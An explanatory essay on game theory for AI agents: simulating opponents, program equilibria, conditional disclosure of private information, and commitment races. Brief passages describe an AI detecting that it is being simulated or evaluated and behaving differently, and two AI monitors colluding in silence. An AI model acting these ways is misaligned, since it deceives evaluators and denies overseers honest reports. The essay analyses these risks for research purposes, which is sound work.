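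Alice simulates just as often when simulation gets cheaper, because her rate has to keep Bob indifferent and his payoffs don't depend on what she pays. If the cost fell from 2 to 1, she would still simulate 80 per cent of the time, but Bob would send a thief only 1 per cent of the time. If the cost rose above about 16.7, she would rather walk away.

An equilibrium without trust also remains. If Alice expects betrayal at least 90 per cent of the time, simulation isn't worth 2 to her and she walks away. Bob then gets nothing no matter which robot he sends, so he has no reason to send a better one.

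### Where simulation helps and where it harms

Kovařík and colleagues proved in 2023 that this benefit extends to a wide class of games in which lack of trust in the simulated player is the only obstacle to mutual gain. Suppose a binding promise from that player would make both sides better off than in any equilibrium without one. If simulation takes few enough resources, it then creates an equilibrium that is also better for both sides than any equilibrium without the promise. The exceptions are some games with ties.

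In zero-sum games, where one side's gain is the other's loss, simulation can help only the simulator. But in other games, simulation can leave the simulator worse off, even when it is free and voluntary. In the following game, the row player may simulate the column player. The row player's payoff comes first.

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Up | 0, 3 | 1, 2 |
| Down | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |

Without simulation, the column player chooses Left, which is better for it in either row. The row player responds with Down and gets 2. With free simulation, the column player can choose Right, expecting the row player to simulate it and respond with Up. The column player then gets 2 instead of 1, and the row player gets 1 instead of 2. Simulation in effect lets the column player move first. In a bargain, an agent could similarly benefit from being predictably stubborn.

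Simulation can also harm both sides. Suppose two partners can each earn 100 from a joint business, and the first would then protect its earnings with a password. The second would be foolish to guess the password, because a wrong guess leads to prison. But if it could simulate the first partner cheaply, it would learn the password and steal the money. The first partner foresees this and refuses to start the business. Kovařík and colleagues also describe a game in which both players do best when simulation has an intermediate cost.

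They prove that there is probably no fast method for deciding whether simulation helps in an arbitrary game. But the equilibria are easy to compute when payoffs have no special pattern and simulating Bob's robot barely lowers Alice's payoff. The results assume that the prediction is perfect and that Alice simulates the same robot she will deal with, although Bob could show her fake code or change the robot afterwards. A capable AI system might also notice that it is in a simulation and behave differently.

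### Randomness that the simulator cannot predict

If Bob's robot has a source of randomness that Alice cannot reproduce, she can learn by simulating it how likely it is to betray her, but not whether it will. Kovařík and colleagues showed in 2024 that such randomness eliminates the cooperative equilibrium in the trust game.

Suppose Bob replaces an honest robot with one that cooperates 99 per cent of the time. If Alice simulates it, she will still trust it, because she expects 18.8 from doing so. Bob earns 20.8 instead of 20, and he can lower the robot's cooperation rate further.

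| Robot cooperates | Alice's expected payoff from trusting, before the cost of simulation | Bob's expected payoff if Alice trusts |
|---|---|---|
| 100 per cent | 20 | 20 |
| 99 per cent | 18.8 | 20.8 |
| 85 per cent | 2 | 32 |
| 83.3 per cent | 0 | 33.3 |

At 85 per cent, Alice just recovers the cost of the simulation. But she has already paid that cost by the time she decides whether to trust the robot, so Bob can lower the rate to 83.3 per cent, where trusting and walking away are equally good for her and the model assumes that she trusts. Alice foresees this, so she won't pay to simulate. If she trusted the robot without simulating it, Bob would be tempted to send a thief, so she walks away.

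Cooperation becomes possible again if Alice can also trust the robot partially. Suppose that under partial trust, each side gains 10 if the robot cooperates, while Alice loses 25 and Bob gains 25 if it betrays. If Alice simulates a robot that cooperates less than 88.2 per cent of the time, she now trusts it only partially, which is worse for Bob. In equilibrium, Bob sends a robot that cooperates 88.2 per cent of the time with probability 92 per cent, and otherwise sends one that always betrays. Alice simulates 31 per cent of the time and otherwise trusts partially without simulating. Her expected payoff is about 3.4 and his is about 17.2, so both still gain.

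Kovařík and colleagues prove that this weaker form of simulation cannot help both sides when the simulated player sees the simulator's move before choosing its own. That order of moves is common in bargaining, where one side responds to the other's offer. But unpredictable randomness solves the password problem, because a partner can choose its password at random and stay predictable in everything else.

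### Simulations inside simulations

*Recursive Joint Simulation in Games* (Kovarik, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) studies agents that both watch the same simulation of their encounter before they act. A single simulation would not stop A and B from attacking each other. If the simulated agents see no simulation, A and B can tell that they are real because they have seen one. They then know that nobody will react to what they do next, so they attack.

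The simulated agents must therefore watch a simulation too, and so must the agents inside that one. To keep the chain finite, the device that runs the simulations has a small chance at each layer, say 1 per cent, of not starting another. The agents in the deepest layer act without seeing anything. The agents in the layer above see those actions and then act, and so on up to the real agents. Only the real agents' actions affect the payoffs.

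Suppose both agents hold back unless they have seen a strike in one of the simulations. An agent that has seen no strike has a 1 per cent chance of being real, however many simulations it has watched. If it strikes and is real, it gains 0.05. If it strikes in a simulation, the agents in every layer above see the strike and attack each other, so its real counterpart loses 0.15. It expects −0.148 from striking and 0 from holding back, the same values as against Oesterheld's program.

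Kovarik and colleagues prove that this arrangement is strategically equivalent to playing the original game repeatedly, with later rounds counting for less. The deepest simulation corresponds to the first round. The equivalence also holds for an agent that reasons from its own perspective about whether it is real or simulated. Known results about repeated games, including folk theorems, therefore apply. Joint simulation can support a wider range of cooperative outcomes than Oesterheld's program, in which each side simulates the other separately.

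Some of those outcomes are unfair, so joint simulation can make an agreement stable without ensuring that it is fair. For example, A could insist on striking without retaliation whenever the number of simulations below is divisible by ten, and threaten permanent attack if B resisted. With the numbers above, B would lose about 0.02 on average by accepting and about 0.15 by resisting, so it would accept.

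### Seeing only part of the code

Agents will often know less about each other than they do in these models. An agent may be able to test another without seeing its weights, or may know only which company built it. Duclaux and colleagues represent this partial transparency by giving each program a belief about which program it faces. The belief can range from identifying the opponent exactly to containing no information.

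They prove that partial information may not help at all. Suppose A can observe B's program only in a fixed set of tests. B can submit a program that holds back in every test but strikes in the real encounter, provided it can distinguish the two. If both players can always change their programs in ways the tests don't detect, program equilibria without randomisation produce exactly the same outcomes as the original game. A and B would both strike, however many tests each had passed. Read access helps only if it reveals what a program will do when the outcome matters. AI developers face the same problem when a model can detect that it is being evaluated.

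This theorem does not imply that more transparency always produces more cooperation, a question that Duclaux and colleagues leave open but explore by experiment. They had eight simple programs play a Prisoner's Dilemma, including DupocBot, CupodBot, one that always cooperates and one that always defects. The payoffs were 2 each for mutual cooperation and 0 each for mutual defection. When only one program defected, it received 3 and its opponent received −1. Transparency was scored from 0 to 1 by how much of a program's uncertainty about its opponent the information removed. A caution setting determined how confident a program had to be that its opponent was one it would cooperate with.

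Cooperation appeared suddenly as transparency rose. With the caution setting at 0.8, when programs received information about each other's behavior, every equilibrium at a transparency of 0.47 led to mutual defection, but a fully cooperative equilibrium appeared at 0.48. Duclaux and colleagues also simulated populations in which programs that earned more became more common, and at 0.48 every population reached full cooperation. At a caution setting of 0.5, the threshold was 0.14, or 0.07 when programs learned how similar their code was. Programs that required certainty cooperated only under full transparency.

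### When cooperation is collusion

Peace between A and B benefits both owners, but cooperation between agents can harm people who rely on them to check each other. Suppose a company uses two AI systems to report each other's misconduct. If each would gain by reporting the other but both prefer mutual silence to mutual reporting, they face a Prisoner's Dilemma in which cooperation means collusion. Duclaux and colleagues conclude from their experiment that designers of oversight systems should control how much the agents can learn about each other.

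The evidence for this link comes from eight small programs in one game. Duclaux and colleagues expect the same effect in advanced language models but did not test any. DupocBot also loses its protection under partial transparency, because it may cooperate based on a mistaken belief about its opponent.

Duclaux and colleagues formalised their framework in Lean, a programming language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. The formalisation contains about 159,000 lines, most written by AI agents. Readers don't need to trust those agents because Lean checks their proofs. The formalisation covers what happens when particular programs meet. The claim about collusion rests on equilibria and simulated populations that the researchers computed from those outcomes.

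The formalisation also settles what happens when DupocBot meets CupodBot, a question that Critch, Michael Dennis and Stuart Russell had left open in 2022. The two programs are identical except that each has "cooperate" where the other has "defect". Swapping these words throughout a proof gives another valid proof of the same length, because the proof system treats the two actions symmetrically and contains no information about the payoffs. The programs must therefore take opposite actions when they meet. DupocBot never cooperates with a program that defects against it, so DupocBot defects and CupodBot cooperates.

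The same 2022 paper describes a program that defects if it can prove "if I cooperate, you will defect". Critch and colleagues stated that it would cooperate with a program that always cooperates, but Duclaux and colleagues prove that it defects against everyone if the limit on proof length is high enough. If the program finds the proof, it defects, so "I cooperate" is false and the whole statement is true whatever the opponent does. Löb's theorem then guarantees that the proof exists.

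In a larger set of twelve programs, the formalisation determines the outcome for 69 of 78 pairs. The other nine depend on an unsolved problem in logic. For example, one program may cooperate only because its search for a certain proof fails. To predict that cooperation, DupocBot has to prove that the search will fail, and that proof may be longer than DupocBot's limit. For their main results, Duclaux and colleagues assumed that such proofs are too long to find. Under the opposite assumption, high transparency still led to full cooperation, but there was no longer a single threshold above which full cooperation always appeared.

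## Disclosing only to a rival that has bound itself

A strong B keeps its files closed because A would use them to find B's weak point and attack it. DiGiovanni and Clifton propose conditional disclosure, in which B opens its files only if A has already bound itself to use what it learns in an agreed way. Their theory combines the verifiable evidence that leads sellers to disclose with the conditional promises that lead two programs to cooperate.

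### The dispute between A and B, solved

Before A sees anything, it binds itself to give B a share equal to B's chance of winning and not to strike the weak point. B then opens its files. A strong B gets 0.7 and a weak B gets 0.3, without a fight in either case.

| | Ordinary bargaining | Conditional disclosure | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong B | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.10 |
| Weak B | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
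| B on average | 0.44 | 0.54 | 0.10 |
| A on average | 0.44 | 0.46 | 0.02 |
| Both together | 0.88 | 1.00 | 0.12 |

The total gain is the 0.12 that fighting would have wasted. A's average gain is small because its loss when B is weak offsets most of its gain when B is strong. If B is strong, A keeps 0.3 instead of the 0.2 it would expect from a fight. If B is weak, A keeps 0.7 instead of the 0.8 it could have kept by offering 0.2. B is weak in four cases out of ten, and A will regret the deal in those cases, so it must bind itself before it sees the files.

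The deal also depends on real evidence of B's strength. If A gave 0.7 to any B that merely claimed to be strong, a weak B would make the claim and gain 0.4. A would then keep 0.3 whatever B's type, less than the 0.36 it expects from fighting every B.

### A device that makes two decisions

A promise that depends on the other side's promise can be circular. In an example from *A commitment folk theorem* (Kalai et al., 2010), two shops each advertise a price of $500 and promise to undercut any competitor by $50, so no pair of prices fits both advertisements.

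Kalai and colleagues solve this by making each commitment depend on the other side's commitment instead of on the resulting action. Each shop's advertisement would have to name a definite price for every advertisement the other shop might print. They also imagine a divorce in which each spouse can hire a flexible lawyer or a tough one, and the lawyers know each other's kind. A tough lawyer is always aggressive, while a flexible lawyer cooperates with other flexible lawyers and is aggressive towards tough ones. If both spouses hire flexible lawyers, neither gains by switching. There is no circularity because each lawyer reacts to the kind of lawyer on the other side.

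A commitment device is anything that fixes an agent's behaviour, such as a lawyer with instructions, a contract or a program. DiGiovanni and Clifton's devices each have two functions. For an agent i of type t, the response function r(d, c) gives the agent's action when the other agent's device is d and a random signal that everyone can see is c. The disclosure function y(d) equals 1 if the agent shows its type to the owner of device d and 0 if it does not. An agent that discloses must show its true type.

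Each agent submits its device after learning its own type. In the equilibrium that DiGiovanni and Clifton construct, every type of B submits the same device, so A learns nothing from B's choice. B's type affects only what the device does afterwards.

### What the theorem guarantees

The theorem covers payoffs that are feasible and interim individually rational. Payoffs are feasible if some joint plan produces them, possibly with the help of the random signal. They are interim individually rational if, for each agent, the others have a punishment under which no type of that agent could secure more than the payoff gives it. "Interim" refers to the time when each agent knows its own type but not the others'.

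DiGiovanni and Clifton prove that the equilibrium payoffs of their game are exactly those that meet both conditions. These include every efficient payoff that gives each type at least what it could secure under punishment. Equilibrium payoffs do not have to be incentive compatible.

In the running example, A can hurt B most by offering nothing and striking one of the two places at random. B then fights and loses another 0.1 on average from the strike, so a strong B can secure 0.5 and a weak B 0.1. B can hurt A most by keeping its files closed and rejecting every offer, which leaves A with an expected 0.6 × 0.2 + 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.36. The deal gives A and both types of B more than these amounts, so the theorem applies. The following devices carry out the deal.

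| | If the other agent submitted the agreed device | If it submitted any other device |
|---|---|---|
| A's device | Offers B its chance of winning and does not strike | Offers nothing and strikes one place at random |
| B's device | Opens the files and accepts that offer | Keeps the files closed and rejects every offer |

### The proof

The first step is to check that each device has the information it needs. A's offer depends on B's strength, but A's device makes that offer only if B submitted the agreed device, and in that case B has disclosed its strength. With three or more agents, those who submitted the agreed devices disclose their types to one another even when another agent deviates, so they can choose a punishment that depends on all their types.

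The second step is to check that no type gains by submitting a different device. Suppose A submits a device that would read the files and then strike. If B disclosed to it, A would get 0.51 instead of 0.46. But B's device opens the files only to the agreed device, so they stay closed and A gets at most 0.36. A strong B that deviates gets at most 0.5 instead of 0.7, and a weak B at most 0.1 instead of 0.3. In general, a deviator gets no more than it could secure under punishment, and every type's agreed payoff is at least that much. The same punishment deters every type, so the punishers don't need to know which type deviated.

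Conversely, if a payoff is not interim individually rational, then whatever the other agents do, some type could secure more than the payoff gives it. That type would submit a device that takes its best action, so the payoff cannot arise in equilibrium.

No incentive compatibility condition is needed because a weak B cannot pass for a strong one. A's offer depends on what the files show. A weak B can change only its device, and doing so leads to punishment.

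### Why the punisher keeps its own secrets

Suppose B opened its files to every A and only then punished those with the wrong device. A could submit any device, read the files and strike the right place while B fought it, which would raise its expected payoff from 0.36 to 0.41. A would still prefer the deal, which gives it 0.46, but B could no longer hold A to any outcome worth less than 0.41. In other games, the information might reduce the harm from punishment so much that no efficient deal could be enforced.

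This is the main difference from Peters and Szentes's *Definable and Contractible Contracts* (2012), which also studies players with private information and contracts that depend on one another. In a 2009 version of the paper, Peters and Szentes explain that a player's contract depends on its type and so reveals that type. A player who plans to deviate can make its own commitment depend on what the others' contracts reveal. The others can punish it more severely by exploiting whatever uncertainty about their types remains. DiGiovanni and Clifton conclude that unconditional disclosure leaves the punisher open to exploitation and so reduces the set of outcomes the contracts can support.

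Celik and Peters point out in *Reciprocal Relationships and Mechanism Design* that Kalai and colleagues avoid an infinite regress by restricting which contracts players can choose. Peters and Szentes instead allow any contract that a player can write in a formal language, and identify each contract by a code number. When there is no private information, their equilibrium contracts compare these numbers much as Tennenholtz's program compares texts.

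### What each power adds

Kalai and colleagues proved a fuller version of Tennenholtz's folk theorem for two players without private information, and noticed that the choice of a device can also convey information. In their example, a treasure lies in one of three places, and two players must meet there to get it. Each lives in one of the places and knows only whether the treasure is there. If they can't communicate, they find it at most two times in three. With devices, they can always meet at the treasure. A player with the treasure at home chooses a device that always stays there. A player without it chooses a device that goes to the other player's home if the other player's device stays there, and to the third place if not. This works because both players want to find the treasure, whereas a weak B would choose whatever device a strong B chose.

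*A folk theorem for Bayesian games with commitment* (Forges, 2013) extended the theorem to players with private information that they cannot prove. The equilibrium payoffs are then those that are feasible, interim individually rational and incentive compatible. In the running example, these conditions rule out giving a strong B more than a weak B without fighting. They allow a share of 0.6 for both types, which is efficient. DiGiovanni and Clifton describe conditional disclosure as necessary for efficiency in their war example, but with the numbers used here, it is necessary only if B's share is to depend on its strength.

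It is necessary for efficiency itself when A thinks a strong B is unlikely. A flat share must give B at least 0.5, because a strong B can secure that much even under punishment. If A puts the probability of a strong B below 1/4, it expects more than 0.5 from fighting every B, so no flat share satisfies both sides.

DiGiovanni and Clifton compare the effects of different kinds of disclosure when agents can already make conditional commitments about their actions. The table shows which feasible and individually rational payoffs the agents can reach.

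| | An agent can show only everything or nothing | An agent can also show part of its information |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure can depend on the other side's commitment | No further condition | No further condition |
| Disclosure cannot depend on it | Every type would disclose anyway, or the payoff is incentive compatible | Every type would disclose anyway, or the payoff is incentive compatible given what stays hidden after unravelling |

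If B could show its strength without revealing its weak point, it would belong in the bottom right-hand cell. Unravelling would reveal its strength, and no type of B would gain by lying about the hidden weak point, so the agents could reach an efficient deal without conditional disclosure.

Partial evidence does not always help. In another of DiGiovanni and Clifton's examples, a village's warriors camp on a mountain, with stronger warriors higher up. An attacker wants to land as close to the warriors as possible, while the village wants it to land as far up the mountain as possible. A village with weak warriors therefore doesn't want to reveal that they are low down, near its houses. In the equilibrium DiGiovanni and Clifton describe, the 62 per cent of villages with the weakest warriors disclose nothing and end up at war.

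### Two firms that both pay to compete

Conditional disclosure can also help when both sides have private information. DiGiovanni and Clifton take an example from Dan Kovenock, Florian Morath and Johannes Münster (2015), in which two firms compete for a good in an all-pay auction. The higher bidder wins, but both firms pay their bids, as rivals do when they spend money on lobbying or research. Each firm's value for the good is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, and each can prove its value before bidding.

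In one equilibrium, neither firm discloses, and a firm with value s bids s²/2. The firm with the higher value always wins, but the two bids together waste 1/3 on average, which is half the good's average value to the winner. If both firms disclosed, the one with the higher value could bid almost nothing and the other 0. Without a commitment, neither firm could rely on the other to bid this way.

| | Firm with value 0.8 expects | Firm with value 0.3 expects | Both firms together, on average |
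|---|---|---|---|
| Neither discloses and both bid | 0.32 | 0.045 | 0.33 |
| Both bid 0 and a coin decides | 0.40 | 0.15 | 0.50 |
| Both disclose and the higher value wins almost for free | 0.64 | 0.09 | 0.67 |

The arrangement in the last row is not incentive compatible, because the firm with the lower value would claim a higher one if it could. Without verified disclosure, the firms could commit to bidding 0 and letting a coin toss decide, but the good would go to the firm with the lower value half the time. Conditional disclosure makes the arrangement in the last row possible. A firm with a value below 0.5 would still prefer the coin toss, so the two firms might disagree about which arrangement to use.

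### A program that carries out the deal

The devices in the theorem recognise only one exact counterpart, so they are as brittle as a program that cooperates only with its copy. DiGiovanni and Clifton therefore wrote εGroundedFairSIRBot, a program that evaluates other programs by their behaviour. SIR stands for "strategic information revelation", and ε is a small probability. The program extends Oesterheld's, which usually simulates its opponent and copies the result but sometimes cooperates without simulating. The new program can return either an action or a decision about disclosure.

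To choose an action, the program usually makes two checks:

1. It runs the other program to find out whether that program would disclose. If not, it punishes.
2. It runs the other program again to find out which action it would take. If that action is the other side's part of the deal, it carries out its own part. Otherwise it punishes.

The program runs the same two checks and discloses if the other program passes both. With more than two agents, it also discloses to those that help punish a deviator.

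If the other program makes the same checks, each call leads to two more, and ten levels down there are about a thousand. Oesterheld's solution no longer works, because each call would stop at random, independently of the others, and a thousand calls would almost never all stop together. DiGiovanni and Clifton instead use a shared random signal. It supplies one number for each level, drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, and every call can read the numbers for its own level and the next.

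If a level's number is below ε, every disclosure call at that level discloses immediately. If the next level's number is also below ε, the action calls can finish too. Each action call runs a shortened version of the other program's disclosure decision, which stops if it reaches a call to another program. When the other program is a copy, the shortened version discloses immediately, and the action call carries out its part of the deal. All the calls at earlier levels then get cooperative answers and cooperate too, so two copies always carry out the deal.

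Two successive numbers below ε are certain to come up eventually, so the program halts with probability 1. But with ε = 0.01, this takes about 10,100 levels on average. Since the number of calls doubles at almost every level, no computer could run them all separately. A practical version would have to store and reuse its results, which it can do because identical calls at the same level have the same answer.

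A program that deviates can escape punishment only if at least one of the first two numbers is below ε. The probability that neither is below ε is (1 − ε)², or 0.9801 when ε is 0.01. DiGiovanni and Clifton prove that no type can gain more than u((1 − ε)⁻² − 1) by deviating, where u is the highest payoff any player can get. With u = 1 and ε = 0.01, the bound is about 0.02. Raising ε to 0.1 shortens the chain to 110 levels on average but increases the bound to 0.23.

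The bound allows for the worst possible game, but in the running example A would lose by deviating. Even if it took the whole prize and struck the right place whenever it escaped punishment, it would gain 0.59 in 2 per cent of cases and lose 0.1 in the rest, so on average it would lose about 0.09.

The signal must not reveal how deep a call is; otherwise, a program could cooperate in simulations and deviate in the real encounter. About 1 per cent of the time, the shortened check leads the program to punish a cooperative opponent that would have needed to run another program before deciding to disclose.

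DiGiovanni and Clifton call their paper the first study of program equilibrium with private information. They leave open how to build such a program with machine learning, though they believe learned strategies could replace the lines of code that specify which action to take.

### How much depends on the assumptions

The theorem assumes that commitments always hold. Suppose instead that A's commitment may fail completely, and that if it does, A offers a strong B only 0.6 and strikes. If B discloses, it gets 0.4 when the commitment fails and 0.7 when it holds, compared with 0.6 if it stays silent and fights. B should therefore disclose if the commitment is at least 2/3 likely to hold. The same threshold applies to a weak B.

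A commitment must also cover every harmful use of the information. The model lists everything A can do, so A's device can explicitly rule out the strike. Outside the model, A might pass the files to another agent or learn a method from them that it uses years later. If uncovered uses would lower B's payoff by more than 0.1 in total, B does better by staying silent.

The disclosure must also be genuine. Suppose a weak B could forge a strong B's files, and A would punish any forgery it noticed. B gets 0.7 if the forgery succeeds, 0.1 if it fails, and 0.3 if it is honest, so B does better by forging if it would succeed more than a third of the time. With software agents, a rival that reads an agent's code to check its commitment may also find the agent's private information there. DiGiovanni and Clifton suggest keeping the code for an agent's strategy separate from its private information, or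 letting copies of the agents inspect each other in a sealed box.

The common prior matters more because it makes A and B agree on what the evidence means than because it makes them agree on how often B is strong. The deal gives A 0.1 more than A would expect under punishment, whatever probability A assigns to a strong B. But if A read the files and put B's chance of winning at 0.4 while B put it at 0.7, A would expect 0.5 from fighting and B would expect 0.6, so no division of the prize would satisfy both. The agents could agree beforehand on a formula that turns the files into a share, but each would want a formula that favoured itself.

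Agents can create a shared random signal without a trusted third party when they only need to choose between two outcomes. Kalai and colleagues describe a contract under which each player submits the number 1 or 2 in a sealed envelope. If the numbers match, the first player gets the prize, and otherwise the second does. Either player can make the odds even by choosing its number at random, whatever the other does. The signal for DiGiovanni and Clifton's program is harder to supply, because it has to track how deep each program's simulations go without revealing this to the programs. Both agents would need to trust the system that runs them.

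Finally, the agents must aim at the same deal. The theorem supports efficient outcomes that give A anything from 0.36 to 0.66 on average, but it does not determine which one occurs. Suppose B submits a device with the agreed terms of 0.7 for a strong B and 0.3 for a weak one, while A submits a device that offers 0.6 and 0.2. Each device treats the other as a deviation, so B fights and A strikes at random. Their combined expected payoff is 0.675, much less than the 0.88 they would get from ordinary bargaining without devices.

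A milder response to a mismatch would reduce this risk. If both devices returned to ordinary bargaining with B's files closed, the loss from a mismatch would be only the usual 0.12. The original deal would still be an equilibrium, because A and both types of B prefer it to ordinary bargaining. Harsher punishments are necessary only for deals that leave someone worse off than ordinary bargaining would.

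Independently developed agents may be unable to read each other's commitment devices. *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (2025) argues that requiring agents to reveal their commitment strategies or source code may be impractical and lead to incompatible implementations. DiGiovanni and Clifton also doubt that separately trained neural networks would understand each other's commitments unless their developers had coordinated. Their program needs less coordination than exact matching does, but both sides must still specify the same deal.

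Kalai and colleagues compare choosing a deal to choosing among countless contracts in an estate agent's office, where a sale takes place only if buyer and seller sign the same one. They expect the parties to coordinate by talking first. Cheap talk can help because both sides lose if they sign different contracts, even though each would prefer one that favours itself.

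## Commitments, threats and demands that collide

Suppose B has safely proved that it is strong. A settlement would save the 0.2 that the two agents would lose by fighting, but disclosing more information would not determine how to divide it. The examples below count this saving as 1, so an agent that demands 0.6 wants 60 per cent of it, and a fight gives each agent 0.

### Taking turns to make offers

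Ariel Rubinstein showed in 1982 how two fully informed bargainers would divide a gain if neither could bind itself to a demand. They take turns proposing a division, and each refusal makes an eventual deal less valuable. If talks collapse into a fight after 10 per cent of refusals, a share in the next round is worth 0.9 times the same share now. This multiplier is called the discount factor.

Let x be the share of the saving that an agent gets when it makes the offer. An agent that refuses an offer makes the next one and gets x then, which is worth 0.9x now. The proposer therefore offers 0.9x and keeps the rest, so x = 1 − 0.9x, which gives x = 1/1.9, or about 0.53. The other agent accepts the remaining 0.47 at once. If A makes the first offer, a strong B ends up with 0.695 of the whole prize, close to the 0.7 it would get from an equal split of the saving.

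The side that loses less from delay gets more. If B's discount factor were 0.8 and A's were still 0.9, A would get 0.71 by making the first offer.

### Binding oneself to a demand

In a 1956 essay, Thomas Schelling argued that a bargainer can gain by giving up the freedom to concede. He imagined a buyer who values a house at $20,000 but wants to pay only $16,000. The buyer makes an enforceable bet with a third party that he won't pay more than $16,000, and forfeits $5,000 if he does. A price of $17,000 would then cost him $22,000 in all, so the seller has to accept $16,000 or lose the sale.

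B can do the same to A. If B binds itself to fight unless it gets 0.75 of the saving, A must choose between 0.25 and a fight, and it takes the 0.25. When B tied its hands as a signal, it was trying to show that it was strong. Here A already knows B is strong, and the pledge works by changing what B will do.

A binding commitment can make an otherwise empty threat credible. *Which Games are Unaffected by Absolute Commitments?* (Landis and Schwartzbach, 2023) gives the example of an agent that owns a coin and another that threatens nuclear annihilation unless it receives the coin. The owner keeps the coin because the other agent would also destroy itself by carrying out the threat. But if the second agent first installs a program that triggers annihilation automatically unless it receives the coin, the owner hands the coin over.

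Some agents carry out costly threats without any such device. The Effective Altruism Foundation's research agenda on conflict between AI systems gives the example of the ultimatum game, in which one person proposes how to split a sum and both get nothing if the other refuses. People typically refuse unfair splits even though this costs them money. AI systems might acquire similar habits from training alongside other agents. An agent that bargains repeatedly can also make its threats credible by carrying some of them out.

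### When both sides bind themselves

A can also use Schelling's tactic. The table shows the payoffs, A's first, if each agent can bind itself to demand 0.75 before it sees what the other has done.

| | B stays flexible | B binds itself |
|---|---|---|
| A stays flexible | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.25, 0.75 |
| A binds itself | 0.75, 0.25 | 0, 0 |

Game theorists call this game Chicken, after two drivers who each expect the other to swerve. Each agent wants to bind itself if the other stays flexible, and to stay flexible if the other binds itself. In one equilibrium A binds itself and B yields, and in another B binds itself and A yields. In a third, each agent binds itself half the time. Their demands then collide in a quarter of cases, and each agent gets 0.375 on average instead of 0.5.

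Vincent Crawford proposed in 1982 that bargaining breaks down because both sides try to commit themselves without knowing whether they will be able to back down. In a simplified version of his model, each agent can try to commit to demanding a 0.75 share. An attempt succeeds 40 per cent of the time and otherwise leaves the agent flexible. Trying raises an agent's expected share from 0.50 to 0.60 if the rival doesn't try, and from 0.40 to 0.42 if the rival does. Both agents therefore try, regardless of what they expect the other to do, and 16 per cent of the time both succeed and bargaining breaks down. Each agent's expected share is then 0.42, compared with 0.50 if neither tried.

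Dilip Abreu and Faruk Gul (2000) explained how demands can collide even when nobody has a commitment device. Suppose each agent has a 1 per cent chance of being a stubborn type that always demands 0.6 and never accepts less. An ordinary agent can imitate this type by making the same demand and refusing to move. When two ordinary agents do this, each waits for the other to concede. The one that concedes gets 0.4 and the other gets 0.6.

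An agent keeps waiting only if its rival is likely enough to concede. Suppose both agents demand 0.6 of a deal worth 1, and delay reduces the deal's value at a rate of 10 per cent a day. An agent that could get 0.4 by conceding now loses 0.1 × 0.4 × t, or 0.04t, by waiting a short time of t days. If its rival concedes at a rate of λ a day, the agent gains an extra 0.2 with probability λt. The loss and the expected gain are equal when λ is 0.2, so each agent must expect its rival to concede at a rate of 20 per cent a day. In general, if both demand d and the value of a deal shrinks at rate r, the concession rate is r(1 − d)/(2d − 1).

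An ordinary agent does equally well by waiting or by conceding at once, so its expected payoff is what it would get by conceding, 0.4. The two agents together expect 0.8, so they lose a fifth of the saving to delay. The longer neither concedes, the more likely each thinks it is that the other is stubborn. After 23 days, all ordinary agents have conceded.

A slightly stronger reputation for stubbornness helps an agent in this contest. If B's chance of being stubborn were 2 per cent instead of 1, A would concede at the start half the time. An ordinary B would then expect 0.5, while A would still expect 0.4. The loss also depends on which stubborn demands agents can imitate. Abreu and Gul showed that if there are many such demands, and stubborn types are extremely rare, ordinary agents imitate moderate demands. The delay then almost disappears, and the division approaches Rubinstein's.

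### How transparency strengthens threats

A binding demand changes a rival's behaviour only if the rival sees it. Kyle Bagwell showed in 1995 that even a small chance of misreading a commitment can destroy its value. Suppose a device that binds B to its demand costs B 0.01, and A's inspection is right 99 per cent of the time about whether B has installed it. If A were certain that B would install the device, A would dismiss a negative result as an error and give in anyway, so B could save the 0.01 by not installing it. But if A were certain that B would not install it, A would dismiss a positive result, and B would have no reason to pay for the device.

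The argument applies to equilibria in which neither side randomises. Eric van Damme and Sjaak Hurkens showed in 1997 that there is also a randomised equilibrium in which the committed side keeps nearly all its advantage. Imperfect inspection therefore makes commitment less dependable but not useless.

Read access removes much of this uncertainty about both threats and promises. A program that lets A verify that B will keep a peace agreement could also let A verify that B will fight over 0.75. The Effective Altruism Foundation asks whether AI systems that expect to become harder to interpret would hurry to make commitments while others can still verify them.

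Transparency also lets a rival make threats about the commitments themselves. Landis and Schwartzbach illustrate this with the letters of last resort, in which a new British prime minister tells submarine commanders what to do if a nuclear strike destroys the government. An order to retaliate may deter an attack. But suppose an enemy can read the letter and has already committed to attacking if the letter contains that order. Because the enemy committed first, the prime minister must either provoke an attack or leave the country without a deterrent.

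This is already possible with smart contracts, programs on a blockchain that anyone can read and nobody can change once they are running. A contract can threaten a rival unless the rival deploys an exact piece of code, so it only has to check for that code and does not have to analyse programs in general. Landis and Schwartzbach examined two escrow schemes that hold a buyer's payment until delivery. In one, a seller who can make such a commitment can force the buyer to dispute the delivery of goods that arrived, and so lose a deposit, while the other is immune to this attack. They also proved that there is probably no fast way to check whether an arbitrary game is immune to such commitments, though it is easy to check two-player games in which each side sees every earlier move.

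### The race to commit first

If the first agent to commit has an advantage, agents may rush to commit before they understand the situation. Daniel Kokotajlo described this danger in *The Commitment Races problem* (2019). The argument has four steps, each open to an objection.

1. An agent that binds itself first gets more, because its rival does best to adapt. This holds in the table above, but only if the rival sees the commitment and responds to it. An agent gains nothing by committing first against a rival that refuses to yield on principle.
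2. It can therefore pay to commit before finding out what the rival has done. An agent that learns of an earlier commitment has reason to yield, so it may prefer not to look. It could instead bind itself to demand 0.75 unless its rival committed first. That avoids a collision, but it also rewards the rival for being quick.
3. Each agent expects others to reason in the same way, so each commits earlier and with less information. But an agent that expects a collision has reason to hold back. In the table, staying flexible is better if the rival is more than 50 per cent likely to bind itself.
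4. Some of these hasty commitments collide. Agents could reduce the risk by including exceptions, but they would have to foresee the situations in which they need them.

The argument shows that rational agents can end up in a destructive fight, but not how often they would. That depends largely on how long a commitment takes to become visible. If each agent could see the other's commitment instantly, the slower one would yield. The danger is that during the delay, both can bind themselves without knowing that the other has done so.

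A proposed protocol would make that interval harmless by delaying every commitment. Suppose A publishes a demand for 0.75, and B publishes the same demand a second later, before A's demand reaches it. Neither demand becomes binding until a minute has passed. During that minute, each agent records whether it will keep or withdraw its demand, using a cryptographic code that fixes the decision without revealing it. Only the agent that published later may make its decision depend on the other's, so B can record "withdraw if A keeps its demand". A keeps its demand and gets 0.75, and B gets 0.25 instead of fighting. A further rule lets A agree to withdraw in return for a better deal that B proposes during the delay.

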